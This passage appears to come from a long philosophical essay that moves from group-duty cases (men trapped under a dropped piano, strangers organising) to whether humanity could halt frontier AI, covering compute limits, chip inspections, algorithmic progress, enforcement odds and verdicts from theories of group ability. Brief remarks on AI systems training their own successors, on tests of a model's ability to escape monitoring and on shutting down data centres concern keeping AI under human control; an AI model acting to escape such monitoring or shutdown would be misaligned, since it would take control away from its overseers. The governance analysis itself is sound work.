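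Lawford-Smith thinks that the "ought" in Kewa's duty has wide scope, so his duty is to make the whole sentence "I lift, unless I reasonably believe that someone else won't" true. It is like a father's instruction to his daughter to be home by ten unless she has rung to say she'll be late. If she rings at nine and comes home at midnight, she has done what he told her to do. On a narrow-scope reading, Kewa would have a duty to lift if he lacked the belief, and no duty otherwise. His duty would then be like an instruction to the daughter to feed the cat unless she is away, which requires nothing of her if she is away.

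With wide scope, Kewa fails only if he neither lifts nor has the belief. If he has the belief and stays away from the piano, he has fulfilled his duty, whereas with narrow scope he would have had no duty. He has done nothing wrong on either reading, but on the wide-scope reading he still has a duty when the others won't act. Aas thinks this structure is right but that a belief is the wrong thing to require.

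### How everyone can comply while the child dies

Suppose all four men have turned pale and are glancing at the exit. Each has good evidence that at least one of the others is about to run, so none of them lifts, and the child dies. On Lawford-Smith's account, none of the four men is to blame, but the company is, because it ought to have lifted the piano and could have.

It is puzzling that every man could do his duty and leave the company's undone, since a cake cut into eight slices is gone once eight people have each eaten one. Lawford-Smith replies that we could rule this out only by giving each man an unconditional duty to lift. Kewa would then have to stay at the piano after the others had gone, when he should be looking for help, and the child would still be trapped.

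Too much optimism can have the same result. If eight men are in a dark stairwell and any four could lift the piano, each may hear movement and reasonably conclude that enough others have taken hold, so nobody lifts it. Again, nobody has broken Lawford-Smith's rule.

The gap looks worse if the men create it on purpose. Suppose they agree that if they ever drop a piano on someone, they will all run, and later they drop one on the child. Because of the agreement, each has excellent evidence that the others won't help, so by Lawford-Smith's rule none of them has failed in his duty to lift. She accepts this, and thinks they are to blame for making the agreement but not for failing to lift a piano that each was sure he would be lifting alone.

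It doesn't seem enough to blame them for the agreement. Suppose instead that the four men have never discussed accidents, but each is callous and knows that the others are too. Each reasonably believes that the others will walk away, and each would walk away whatever the others did. They have surely still done something wrong, even though they made no agreement.

Goodin (2012) argues in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* that other people's unwillingness excuses you only if you were willing to do your part provided they did theirs. People who are all unwilling therefore can't excuse one another. Aas builds this willingness into the duty itself. When a group ought to do something, each member ought to be ready to do his part if he becomes sure enough that the others will do theirs. The callous men fail this test, and so does each conspirator unless he has since repented and would have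 lifted if the others had.

This is a better account of what members owe, but it doesn't fully close the gap. Four decent men might each be ready to lift the piano and still leave the child under it, because each mistakenly but reasonably believes that the others are about to run. Aas accepts that people who are ready but can't act on their readiness may not be to blame. But these men could have saved the child if one of them had said, "I'll stay if you will."

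### From the company to strangers

Lawford-Smith's 2012 paper concerns group agents and the duties people have as members of one. Suppose the removal men have fled and four strangers come up the stairs. On her view, the strangers aren't a group agent, so there is no group obligation to divide among them.

Much of her analysis still applies. In her later paper, Lawford-Smith notes that the same four structures arise for strangers, and she gives an example of joint necessity that doesn't involve a company. You and two friends come across a broken-down car that only the three of you together could push. Your friends can't stand the driver, so they sit down by the road instead of helping. It would be good if all three of you pushed, but it doesn't follow that you should push by yourself.

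The strangers' duties have a different source, however, because the company dropped the piano, whereas the strangers only have the chance to do some good. Many people think duties to help are weaker than duties to put right a harm one has caused. The gap is also wider for strangers, because if each of them reasonably expects the others to walk on, and the child dies, Lawford-Smith can't even blame the group. This makes it more important to say what each stranger should do while he doesn't yet know what to expect from the rest.

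### Duties to organise

Held suggested that strangers may be to blame for failing to form a group that could act. Collins argued in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that when only a group agent could produce an outcome and no such group exists, individuals have duties to take steps towards forming one. Her 2019 book, *Group Duties*, doesn't always require them to form a group agent. According to Gendreau's (2020) review, Collins holds that if no other group is better placed to help, each person has "a duty to be responsive to the others", with the aim of either producing the outcome or forming a group agent.

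Collins and Lawford-Smith mean different things by "responsive". As Björnsson explains in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Collins means acting on other people so that they respond to the reasons they have. A stranger who shouts "You take that corner!" is responsive in this sense. Lawford-Smith means noticing that several people could do some good together and fitting in with what the others are doing. In her example, a student sees people painting signs for a protest and, without being told, starts attaching the finished signs to pieces of wood.

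Four strangers who were responsive only in Lawford-Smith's sense might stand around the piano waiting for something to fit in with. She similarly warns that if everyone were perfectly flexible, nothing would get done. So at least one person has to be responsive in Collins's sense as well.

Lawford-Smith thinks that responsiveness is enough when people share an aim and their parts are alike or obvious. When the parts are varied and complicated, she thinks individuals should take steps to create a group agent that can assign them. They can signal that they are willing to cooperate if others are, start things off once others have signalled, try to persuade reluctant people, or join or reform an existing organisation. She admits that this may fail, because people who are willing in principle can still disagree about the aim or who should lead. Kahn (2023) applies duties of this kind to harms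 that many uncoordinated actions cause together, and argues that these are the main duties individuals have when such harms are a serious risk.

Wringe (2014), in *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations*, agrees that individuals should help to organise as far as they can. But he derives this from an obligation on the whole group, and complains that Collins treats the duty to organise as a brute moral fact. Collins, in *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, gives an explanation that doesn't need a group obligation. She thinks the value of an outcome and the group's ability to produce it are enough to explain why each member should do something towards it. This seems sufficient for the strangers on the stairs, since "because the four of you could save that child" is a good answer if someone asks why they should start organising.

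### Does organising have to be organised first?

Forming a group is itself something that people can only do together. If Kewa has no duty to lift when he expects no help, by the same reasoning he has no duty to help form a group when he expects nobody else will. Saying that he should first get the others to help form it doesn't solve the problem, because that is also pointless if they won't listen. Lawford-Smith raised this regress herself in 2012 and said that it stops only when someone believes the others will do their shares.

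In 2015 she answered that the steps differ from the joint action in two ways. First, a person can take them alone. Kewa, for example, can shout for help even if nobody comes. Second, they usually take little effort, as with nodding when someone raises an eyebrow or adding one's name to an online list.

We can answer the objection because a step that takes little trouble can be worth taking even if it will probably fail. Being able to take the step alone isn't enough, because Kewa can also push at the piano alone. Suppose shouting is 1 unit of trouble for a stranger and the child's life is worth 1,000. He should shout if there is more than a one in 1,000 chance that this will lead to a rescue. He doesn't need to believe that the others will act, so he doesn't have to secure their cooperation first, which avoids the regress.

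This answer has limits. A prisoner in a labour camp may be shot for signalling, and Lawford-Smith agrees that he may be right not to do it. Björnsson describes a case where signalling would be useless. You, Kim and Jo could save a drowning swimmer, but only if all three of you joined in. Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did, though you have no evidence of this. Björnsson finds it implausible that you have a duty to signal, and says it would be odd to regret not signalling once you learned that they would have refused anyway.

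Collins replies that people have to signal only if the burden is reasonable, and that if the others are utterly stubborn, perhaps no burden is reasonable. She thinks you should still signal if doing so is no burden at all, because Kim and Jo will then know that "the failure is theirs alone". That benefit seems small compared with a drowning. It would be better to say that your signal couldn't have helped, but that you should have made it anyway, because you didn't know this and asking was the easiest way to find out.

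Someone who does know that trying to organise the others would fail is in a different position. Aas imagines people on a beach who are all too lazy for any of them to organise the rest. He doubts that Collins can explain what they do wrong, because it is hard to see why anyone should have to make an attempt that is bound to fail. His own view is that each of them is wrong not to be ready to help if the others will, and that this readiness includes being ready to organise. If a restaurant takes only cash, a customer who ought to be willing to pay for his meal ought to be willing to pay in cash. Similarly, if people can save a swimmer only by organising, anyone who ought to be ready to help save her ought to be ready to help organise.

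### The best pattern or the best response?

Even with these duties in place, a member may have to choose between doing her part in the best thing the group could do and doing what is best given how the others will behave. Lawford-Smith approaches this through an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which an editor asks a professor to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But he is a procrastinator and won't write it if he accepts, so it would be better for him to refuse and let the editor ask somebody else. It seems, then, that he ought to accept and also that he ought not to.

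Jackson and Pargetter answer that what the professor ought to do depends on which options we consider. He should accept and write the review if that is among them, but he should refuse if the only options are refusing and accepting without writing. Lawford-Smith replies that the professor has just one set of options. It includes writing the review, because he is able to write it even though he won't, so he ought to accept and write it.

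In a two-person version of the professor's case, Nadia answers his letters, and only he can write the review. She knows that he won't write it, whatever she says. The best pattern is still for Nadia to accept and for the professor to write, but she can't choose that pattern because the writing is up to him. She therefore ought to refuse on his behalf. Nadia can cite the professor's laziness as an excuse, although he can't. Kewa is in Nadia's position when the other men have gone.

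Lawford-Smith gives another example of this form. It would be best if nobody assaulted women and women didn't carry weapons to defend themselves. It doesn't follow that a woman should go unarmed in a world where men do assault women. Lawford-Smith doubts that appealing to different sets of options will resolve every case like this, but here it helps to recognize that a woman controls whether she carries a weapon but not whether other people are violent.

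Some philosophers give the best pattern more weight. Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, argues that there is sometimes a reason to play one's part in a good group action even if the others are unwilling to play theirs. Wringe holds that when a group ought to do something, each member has an obligation to do her part, although other considerations can outweigh it. Aas sees no reason to posit even this weak obligation when acting on it would be fruitless. Woodard's view is most attractive where a futile contribution does no harm, as with a vote for a party certain to lose. But if Kewa spends five minutes pushing a piano he can't move, he loses time he could have used to find help, and if Slice cuts without Patch, the patient dies in agony. Any reason to play one's part alone must be weak enough for such consequences to outweigh it.

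Usually, though, a member doesn't know what the others will do. Schwenkenbecher describes two ways a passer-by might reason about the motorcyclist trapped under the burning car. She might decide to help lift the car if enough others do, and otherwise to ring for an ambulance. Or she might start from the best thing they could all do, which is to lift the car, and conclude that she should put her hands on it and call the others over. If every passer-by reasons in the first way, they may all wait for one another. Schwenkenbecher favours the second when the evidence suggests that lifting together is the best option. She adds that if others seem unwilling and the need is pressing, a conscientious person should try to persuade them before giving up.

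Collins also thinks that what each member ought to do depends on what members can presume about one another. In a case she discusses with Schwenkenbecher, three women are out riding when one, Jane, falls off her horse. The other two stop and exchange worried glances. Each can now presume that the other wants to help, and should do her part in the best pattern. Climate change and poverty are different, because many people know about them and go on pursuing a comfortable life. Collins thinks each of us should presume that they will continue, and do what is best on that assumption, which may include trying to coordinate with others.

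A member who is trying to predict what the others will do may also influence it. If Kewa shouts "Lift on three!" while Tom is still hesitating, Tom may stay when he would otherwise have run. So if Kewa could still persuade Tom to stay, he shouldn't go off to look for help on the assumption that Tom will run.

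## What halting frontier AI would take, and from whom

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the book's online supplement, states, "Humanity absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress." But Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", though he does want it to slow down.

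Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States strictly regulates medicines, nuclear power and hairdressing, and they think its rules have essentially destroyed its nuclear power industry. These are good examples of one country holding a technology back, but weaker evidence that every country could stop developing one at the same time.

Amodei supports his own claim by saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. These are reasons to think a pause would be a mistake, but they don't show that it would be impossible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI couldn't be built safely, so he evidently thinks at least one company is able to stop.

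Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, think people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 with the help of a verified slowdown by the US and China, according to Axios' *First look*.

### Halting, slowing and pacing

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A halt would stop developers from training anything more capable for a stated period. Slowing would let them keep training more capable systems, but those systems would arrive later.

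"Pacing" is the usual word in the 2026 debate, and Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* uses it for any intentional slowing. But some pacing proposals set conditions for each step forward instead of a speed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in which companies would adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. A company might not have to slow down at all if it met every condition early, but it would in effect have halted if it never met the next one.

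A halt also requires deciding whether the best public model or the best internal model sets the limit. The article by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, included data on models that the company hasn't released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives their scores on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3, and its best public model 179.4. If the public model sets the limit, Anthropic has already crossed it. A limit set by the internal model would let every rival train until it caught up, and inspectors would have to know how good a secret model is.

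### Who would have to do what

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a detailed plan for a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP):

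- above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run;
- below 10²², developers need no permission.

This is stricter than a ban on passing the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a new run of that size would be illegal. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous system, and because better methods let a run of a given size produce a more capable system every year. People could keep using existing models.

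The coalition would enforce these limits through the specialised chips that developers need in large numbers. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and send inspectors to check how they are used. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a chip made for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, an illegal run on an unmonitored cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴.

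A halt would need different things from different people:

| Who | Their part | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Not starting runs above the limit | A rival or a newcomer starts one |
| Governments | Banning such runs, licensing smaller ones, inspecting, and pressing other countries to join | Another government hides a project |
| Chip makers and their suppliers | Recording where new chips go and not supplying outsiders | Buyers already have large stocks |
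| Data-centre operators | Letting inspectors see how customers use the chips | Someone builds a hidden data centre |
| AI researchers | Not working on more powerful general methods, and reporting people who do | Research leaves few visible traces |

Some of these parts can replace others. If every developer chose to stop, no government would have to force them. If governments enforced a ban, developers would only have to obey it, whether or not they agreed with it. Chip makers have unusual leverage because there are so few of them. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that frontier AI relies on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. It depends heavily on a few companies such as TSMC, which makes the chips, and ASML, which makes machines that TSMC needs. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal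 capacity.)

A halt by one country wouldn't be enough. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but let others continue, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the two governments would also have to persuade everyone else to join or prevent them from continuing. Scher and colleagues think the governments could do this by offering security and access to computing for permitted uses, and by using export controls and sanctions if those offers failed. As a last resort, coalition members could disrupt a project by other means.

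Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about what a determined government could do inside its own borders, since governments already ban some kinds of dangerous research. Checking what a distrusted rival government is doing is much harder, and nobody has the authority over countries that a government has over companies. An agreement may therefore need the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes on illegal data centres, which risks war.

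Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a separate difficulty. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. A halt on training wouldn't remove the copies people already have, and someone with a few chips could keep adapting them. This wouldn't break the halt unless it produced something beyond the frontier, but anyone who wanted to cheat could start from an existing model.

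### Algorithms are harder to watch than chips

Better methods of designing and training AI let developers get the same result with fewer operations. Carlsmith thinks progress in these methods is much harder to monitor and prevent than access to chips, because it doesn't need such large, expensive and visible equipment. As the methods improve, any computing power that inspectors have missed becomes more dangerous.

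How much time a halt could buy depends on how fast this happens. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall between 2023 and 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because it includes improvements made after the main stage of training. If the leaders stop and a secret project has a fraction *f* of their computing power, and the amount needed falls *g*-fold a year, the project catches up after this many years:

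ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | With 10% of the leaders' computing power | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 27 months | 53 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

These are the times needed to match the old frontier, but the project would break the halt only by going past it. They also assume that research continues at its usual speed, which is unlikely. A halt would leave researchers with less computing power for experiments and fewer colleagues and papers to learn from, though AI systems that do research could speed up the work.

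Small projects may also gain less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91 per cent of the total efficiency gains, extrapolated to the largest training runs, to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both innovations help more the larger the run is. If future advances are like this, someone with a few hidden chips won't benefit much from them, and limits on chips will hold back algorithmic progress too. The bottom row of the table therefore looks too pessimistic for a small secret project, but we still don't know which row is right.

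Scher and colleagues don't rely on limits to computing power alone. If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year, they would have to cut the number of chips allowed without monitoring just as fast to maintain the same protection. Their limit of 16 chips would drop below two after two years and below one after three, so inspectors would have to start worrying about ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

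They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. These checks would make a secret programme riskier, but a government that wanted one could presumably stop its own researchers from talking. Carlsmith warns that the surveillance needed to be really confident of compliance would itself be frightening.

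Carlsmith concludes that a large, committed coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that algorithmic progress might make a pause of several decades impossible. Scher and colleagues would like the option of a halt lasting decades but accept that it might not hold that long. Whether a halt is feasible therefore depends on how long it is supposed to last, as well as who takes part.

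### What Kaplan's figures change

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan revealed in his 4 December 2026 article that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research as a whole.

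This is a problem for laws that use 10²⁶ operations as their threshold, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do. A halt that banned only larger runs could let several leading developers continue. The draft agreement's limit is a hundred times lower, so it would still cover them, but by a smaller margin than it seems. A run at that limit uses 1 per cent as much computation as a frontier model that took 10²⁶ operations, but 10 per cent as much as one that took only 10²⁵, in which case the shorter times in the table apply.

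Governments could try to limit capability directly. Pachocki's proposal relies partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Developers can measure this single number early, but it doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, when developers reward the model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

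The two measures can also change at very different rates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Radar Digital reports that the rise in general capability scores didn't speed up as much. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and of its ability to escape monitoring. That seems sensible for pacing, where developers need to know when they have reached the next step. But a test of the finished model comes too late to prevent its training, so a halt would still need limits on training.

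Somebody outside the companies also has to check the measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already had a high level of access to Anthropic, which it used to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding confidential information that could help other developers.

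This may have been reasonable, since publishing the methods might have sped up the whole industry. But it shows that even a friendly inspection can reveal something worth stealing. Carlsmith expects the problem to be worse between countries. If an international body had to approve each new American system, it might need to see how the system worked, and the US would assume that some of the body's staff were passing secrets to China. A simple halt avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to approve a new system until the halt ends.

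### Who has said they are willing

Carlsmith regards a lack of political will as the first and most important obstacle to serious restraint, and Scher and colleagues say there isn't yet enough of it for the agreement they propose. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Since then, however, people inside the industry have mostly called for slowing or pacing development rather than stopping it.

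In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI research done by AI. Such tools could make a halt easier later, but the signatories did not ask for one.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the US seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf doubts that the industry should be trusted to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race. A company in the lead has an obvious interest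 in everyone slowing down together, though this doesn't show that Amodei is insincere.

Later that month, the White House and the companies did agree to a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the government was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord shows that several of the organisations needed for a halt can reach an agreement quickly, but they didn't agree to stop or slow anything.

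In November Amodei went further and outlined a law. It would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pace frontier development as a whole. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. According to 机器之心, the company also postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. This is good evidence that a leading developer can hold back by choice, but the delay is short, and Amodei still opposes a general pause.

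*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Congress may become more receptive when the Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but it is unclear whether they would vote for a slowdown, let alone a halt.

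Companies that tried to stop by agreement would also face a legal problem. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Even if the claim fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks about stopping. Companies don't have this problem if they stop independently or because a law requires it.

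China's position matters at least as much as any of this. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for international cooperation and for AI to remain under human control, but didn't propose a halt. Amodei mentions that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to promise a halt.

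### Why each government might wait for the other

Governments that are willing to stop only if their rivals do are in a similar position to Ines and Ruth, the two guards at the dam. Carlsmith argues that a country racing a rival to build superintelligence may do better to hold back if its rival does, because a country that rushes may destroy itself too. People often assume instead that each country would do better to rush whatever the other did. To illustrate, Carlsmith supposes that the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

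We can turn this into a rough calculation. Suppose a government values a future led by its own country at 1, one led by its rival at 0.5, one in between at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to get there first. The government can then expect these values:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| **Government rushes** | 0.5 | 0.35 |

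If it thinks that its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it does better to hold back itself when:

0.675*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0.5*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.46

Nobody knows the real values, but the structure explains why inspections matter so much. A government that can see its rival's data centres has a reason to raise *p*. The structure also explains Carlsmith's warning that announcing that the other side will never stop can be self-fulfilling.

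A government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush whatever it expected of its rival. With no risk of extinction, if the rival holds back, rushing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0.75. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.75 and holding back is worth 0.5. Better inspections therefore wouldn't change the government's mind. Someone would first have to convince it that the danger was real, or make rushing less attractive.

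Even a government that accepts the danger may have reasons to refuse a halt. Carlsmith worries that a halt could let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones, or give too much power to whoever enforces it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead and the benefits of more capable AI, but still think it is worth it.

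## Judging whether humanity could still halt frontier AI

The sentence "humanity could still halt frontier AI" doesn't specify who would have to act, what they would have to stop or for how long. It also makes it easy to confuse whether everyone could do something with whether any one person could get everyone to do it, two questions that Stemplowska separates in her nose-touching example. The people of the world might still be able to stop training AI even though no president or campaigner can get them all to stop.

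### Making the claim precise

One way to make the claim that humanity could still halt frontier AI precise is to say that, as of December 2026, the people of the world can together bring about a two-year halt, starting in 2027, during which nobody trains an AI system more capable than the best one that exists when the halt begins. "The people of the world" means everyone capable of acting, and the best existing system may be one that a company hasn't released. "Still" means that it isn't too late, so the ability has to exist now, although the halt would come later. Collins revised her definition of group ability partly to allow for such a gap, because her earlier version required people to be able to contribute at the time of the outcome.

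We get different claims if we replace "the people of the world" with a smaller group, such as:

- the companies now at the frontier, acting without help from governments;
- the United States, China and the countries that join them, acting against anyone who refuses.

The claim about the companies is almost certainly false for a two-year halt. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so if only the leading companies stopped, others would probably pass them well within two years. The companies might manage a halt of two or three months.

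The coalition's ability to halt frontier AI depends mostly on facts about chips and algorithms, but whether everyone could halt it depends mostly on what it takes for a group to be able to do something.

### A task that consists mostly of omissions

Ending poverty would require a great many people to change what they do, whereas a halt would require no change from almost everyone, because they have never trained frontier AI and couldn't. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar point about a ban, noting that most people don't keep dozens of the best AI chips at home. The decision belongs to the people who run, fund, supply or govern AI developers. They would have to cancel any training runs already under way and keep their AI agents from starting new ones.

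The parts combine easily because each developer can refrain without interfering with another's refraining, unlike the bank customers, whose withdrawals interfere with one another. The pattern is also very robust. If three billion people tried to touch their noses next Tuesday, a few thousand might forget, but developers wouldn't train a frontier model out of forgetfulness.

Developers also know roughly what their part is, since they know how to refrain from starting a training run. Their part is less clear when a planned model would be close to the limit, because they can't always predict how capable it will be. A limit on computing power well below the frontier, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, would leave a margin for models that turn out more capable than expected.

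Without enforcement, a halt is a case of joint necessity, in which every developer capable of passing the frontier must refrain, because a single training run would end it. In Held's subway car, by contrast, the rescue could succeed even if three of the five bystanders stayed in their seats. Each new company that catches up with the leaders makes a halt less likely, because it adds another developer that must refrain.

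If each capable developer has a 95 per cent chance of refraining for the whole period, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refrain is 77 per cent with five developers (0.95⁵) and 36 per cent with twenty (0.95²⁰).

Now suppose two governments agree to enforce the halt. Each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to the agreement, and the halt collapses if either leaves. While both keep to it, they stop a certain share of the developers who try to violate the halt.

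| | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 77% | 36% |
| Governments stop half of the attempts | 80% | 54% |
| Governments stop nine in ten attempts | 88% | 82% |

Enforcement makes little difference with five developers but a large difference with twenty. It also means that a smaller coalition may be enough, because a halt no longer needs every developer's consent. But the halt then depends on the governments keeping to the agreement. If each government had only a 60 per cent chance of doing so, the bottom right figure would fall to 33 per cent, slightly worse than with no enforcement.

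These figures are only illustrations, and the assumption that developers choose independently is unrealistic because they watch one another and face the same temptations. If they all made the same choice, the chance that all refrained would be 95 per cent regardless of their number. The figures also measure how likely developers are to refrain, not whether they can. If every developer tried to refrain, they would almost certainly all succeed.

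Unlike most people, the members of an enforcing coalition would have to find chips, inspect data centres and put pressure on other countries. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests building kill switches into AI chips and preparing emergency shutdowns for large data centres, but concedes that these wouldn't solve the problem on their own.

No coalition would find every chip, so we need to know how much it could afford to miss. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls *g*-fold a year, a secret project can't catch up with the old frontier within *T* years as long as it has less than this share of the leaders' computing power:

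1/*g*ᵀ

For the three estimates of *g* from the last section, the shares are:

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Six-month halt | Two-year halt | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 60% | 13% | 0.003% |
| 16-fold | 25% | 0.4% | practically none |
| 60-fold | 13% | 0.03% | practically none |

A coalition could probably keep a secret project below 13 per cent, but it is much less clear that it could keep one below 0.03 per cent. These limits are somewhat too strict because they assume that research would continue at its usual speed during a halt. It is therefore undetermined whether a coalition could hold a halt for two years. It is fairly plausible that it could hold one for six months, but doubtful that it could hold one for ten years unless it could also stop most research on algorithms.

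### Eight verdicts on the claim about everyone

The accounts of ability disagree about the original claim, that everyone together can bring about a two-year halt.

| Account | Condition | Fact that bears on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawford-Smith (2012) | Each member can do a part without prohibitive risk | Stopping would cost developers a lot but wouldn't endanger their lives | True, if the account covers unorganised groups |
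| Lawford-Smith (2015) | The group would probably succeed if it tried | Humanity has no shared intentions and no procedure for forming them | Ill-formed |
| Schwenkenbecher | Members can do compatible parts, and could in principle combine them on purpose | Everyone can refrain at once, and people can learn what a halt is | True |
| Collins | Each member can contribute to a pattern that robustly secures the outcome | If nobody trains a more capable system, the halt holds | True |
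| Albertzart | The agents can act jointly, and the others are willing | Billions of strangers can't act jointly, and the main governments aren't willing | False |
| Pinkert | Exactly one pattern or first step stands out, and members have the right beliefs about it | More than one limit stands out, and leaders' beliefs are unclear | Undetermined |
| Coalition logic | Some combination of members' actions works whatever outsiders do | No human being is an outsider | True |
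| Stemplowska | Incentives would make success likely, and members can know their parts | Developers know how to stop and can talk to one another | True, though a halt is unlikely |

The claim that humanity could still halt frontier AI is almost trivially true on Collins's definition. "Everyone" includes anybody who might cheat, so if everyone refrains, nobody is left to break the halt. The length of the halt makes little difference, and so does the word "still", because everyone could refrain from training frontier models even if people could do it on their laptops.

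Coalition logic gives the same result. It requires a plan that works whatever outsiders do, but here there are no outsiders, so the requirement adds nothing. AI systems might one day be able to train their own successors. They would then count as outsiders, and people would need a plan that worked whatever those systems did. People have such a plan as long as they can shut down the data centres.

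Schwenkenbecher's definition is harder to apply, because billions of people have never heard of frontier AI. But anyone today could learn what a halt is from a short explanation, so "in principle" everyone can refrain from building frontier AI as part of one. People in the industrial revolution, by contrast, didn't know that burning coal would warm the planet. Schwenkenbecher has also denied that humanity has duties that require its members to coordinate, but a halt requires less coordination than most global projects, and almost none from most people, so "true" seems the better verdict.

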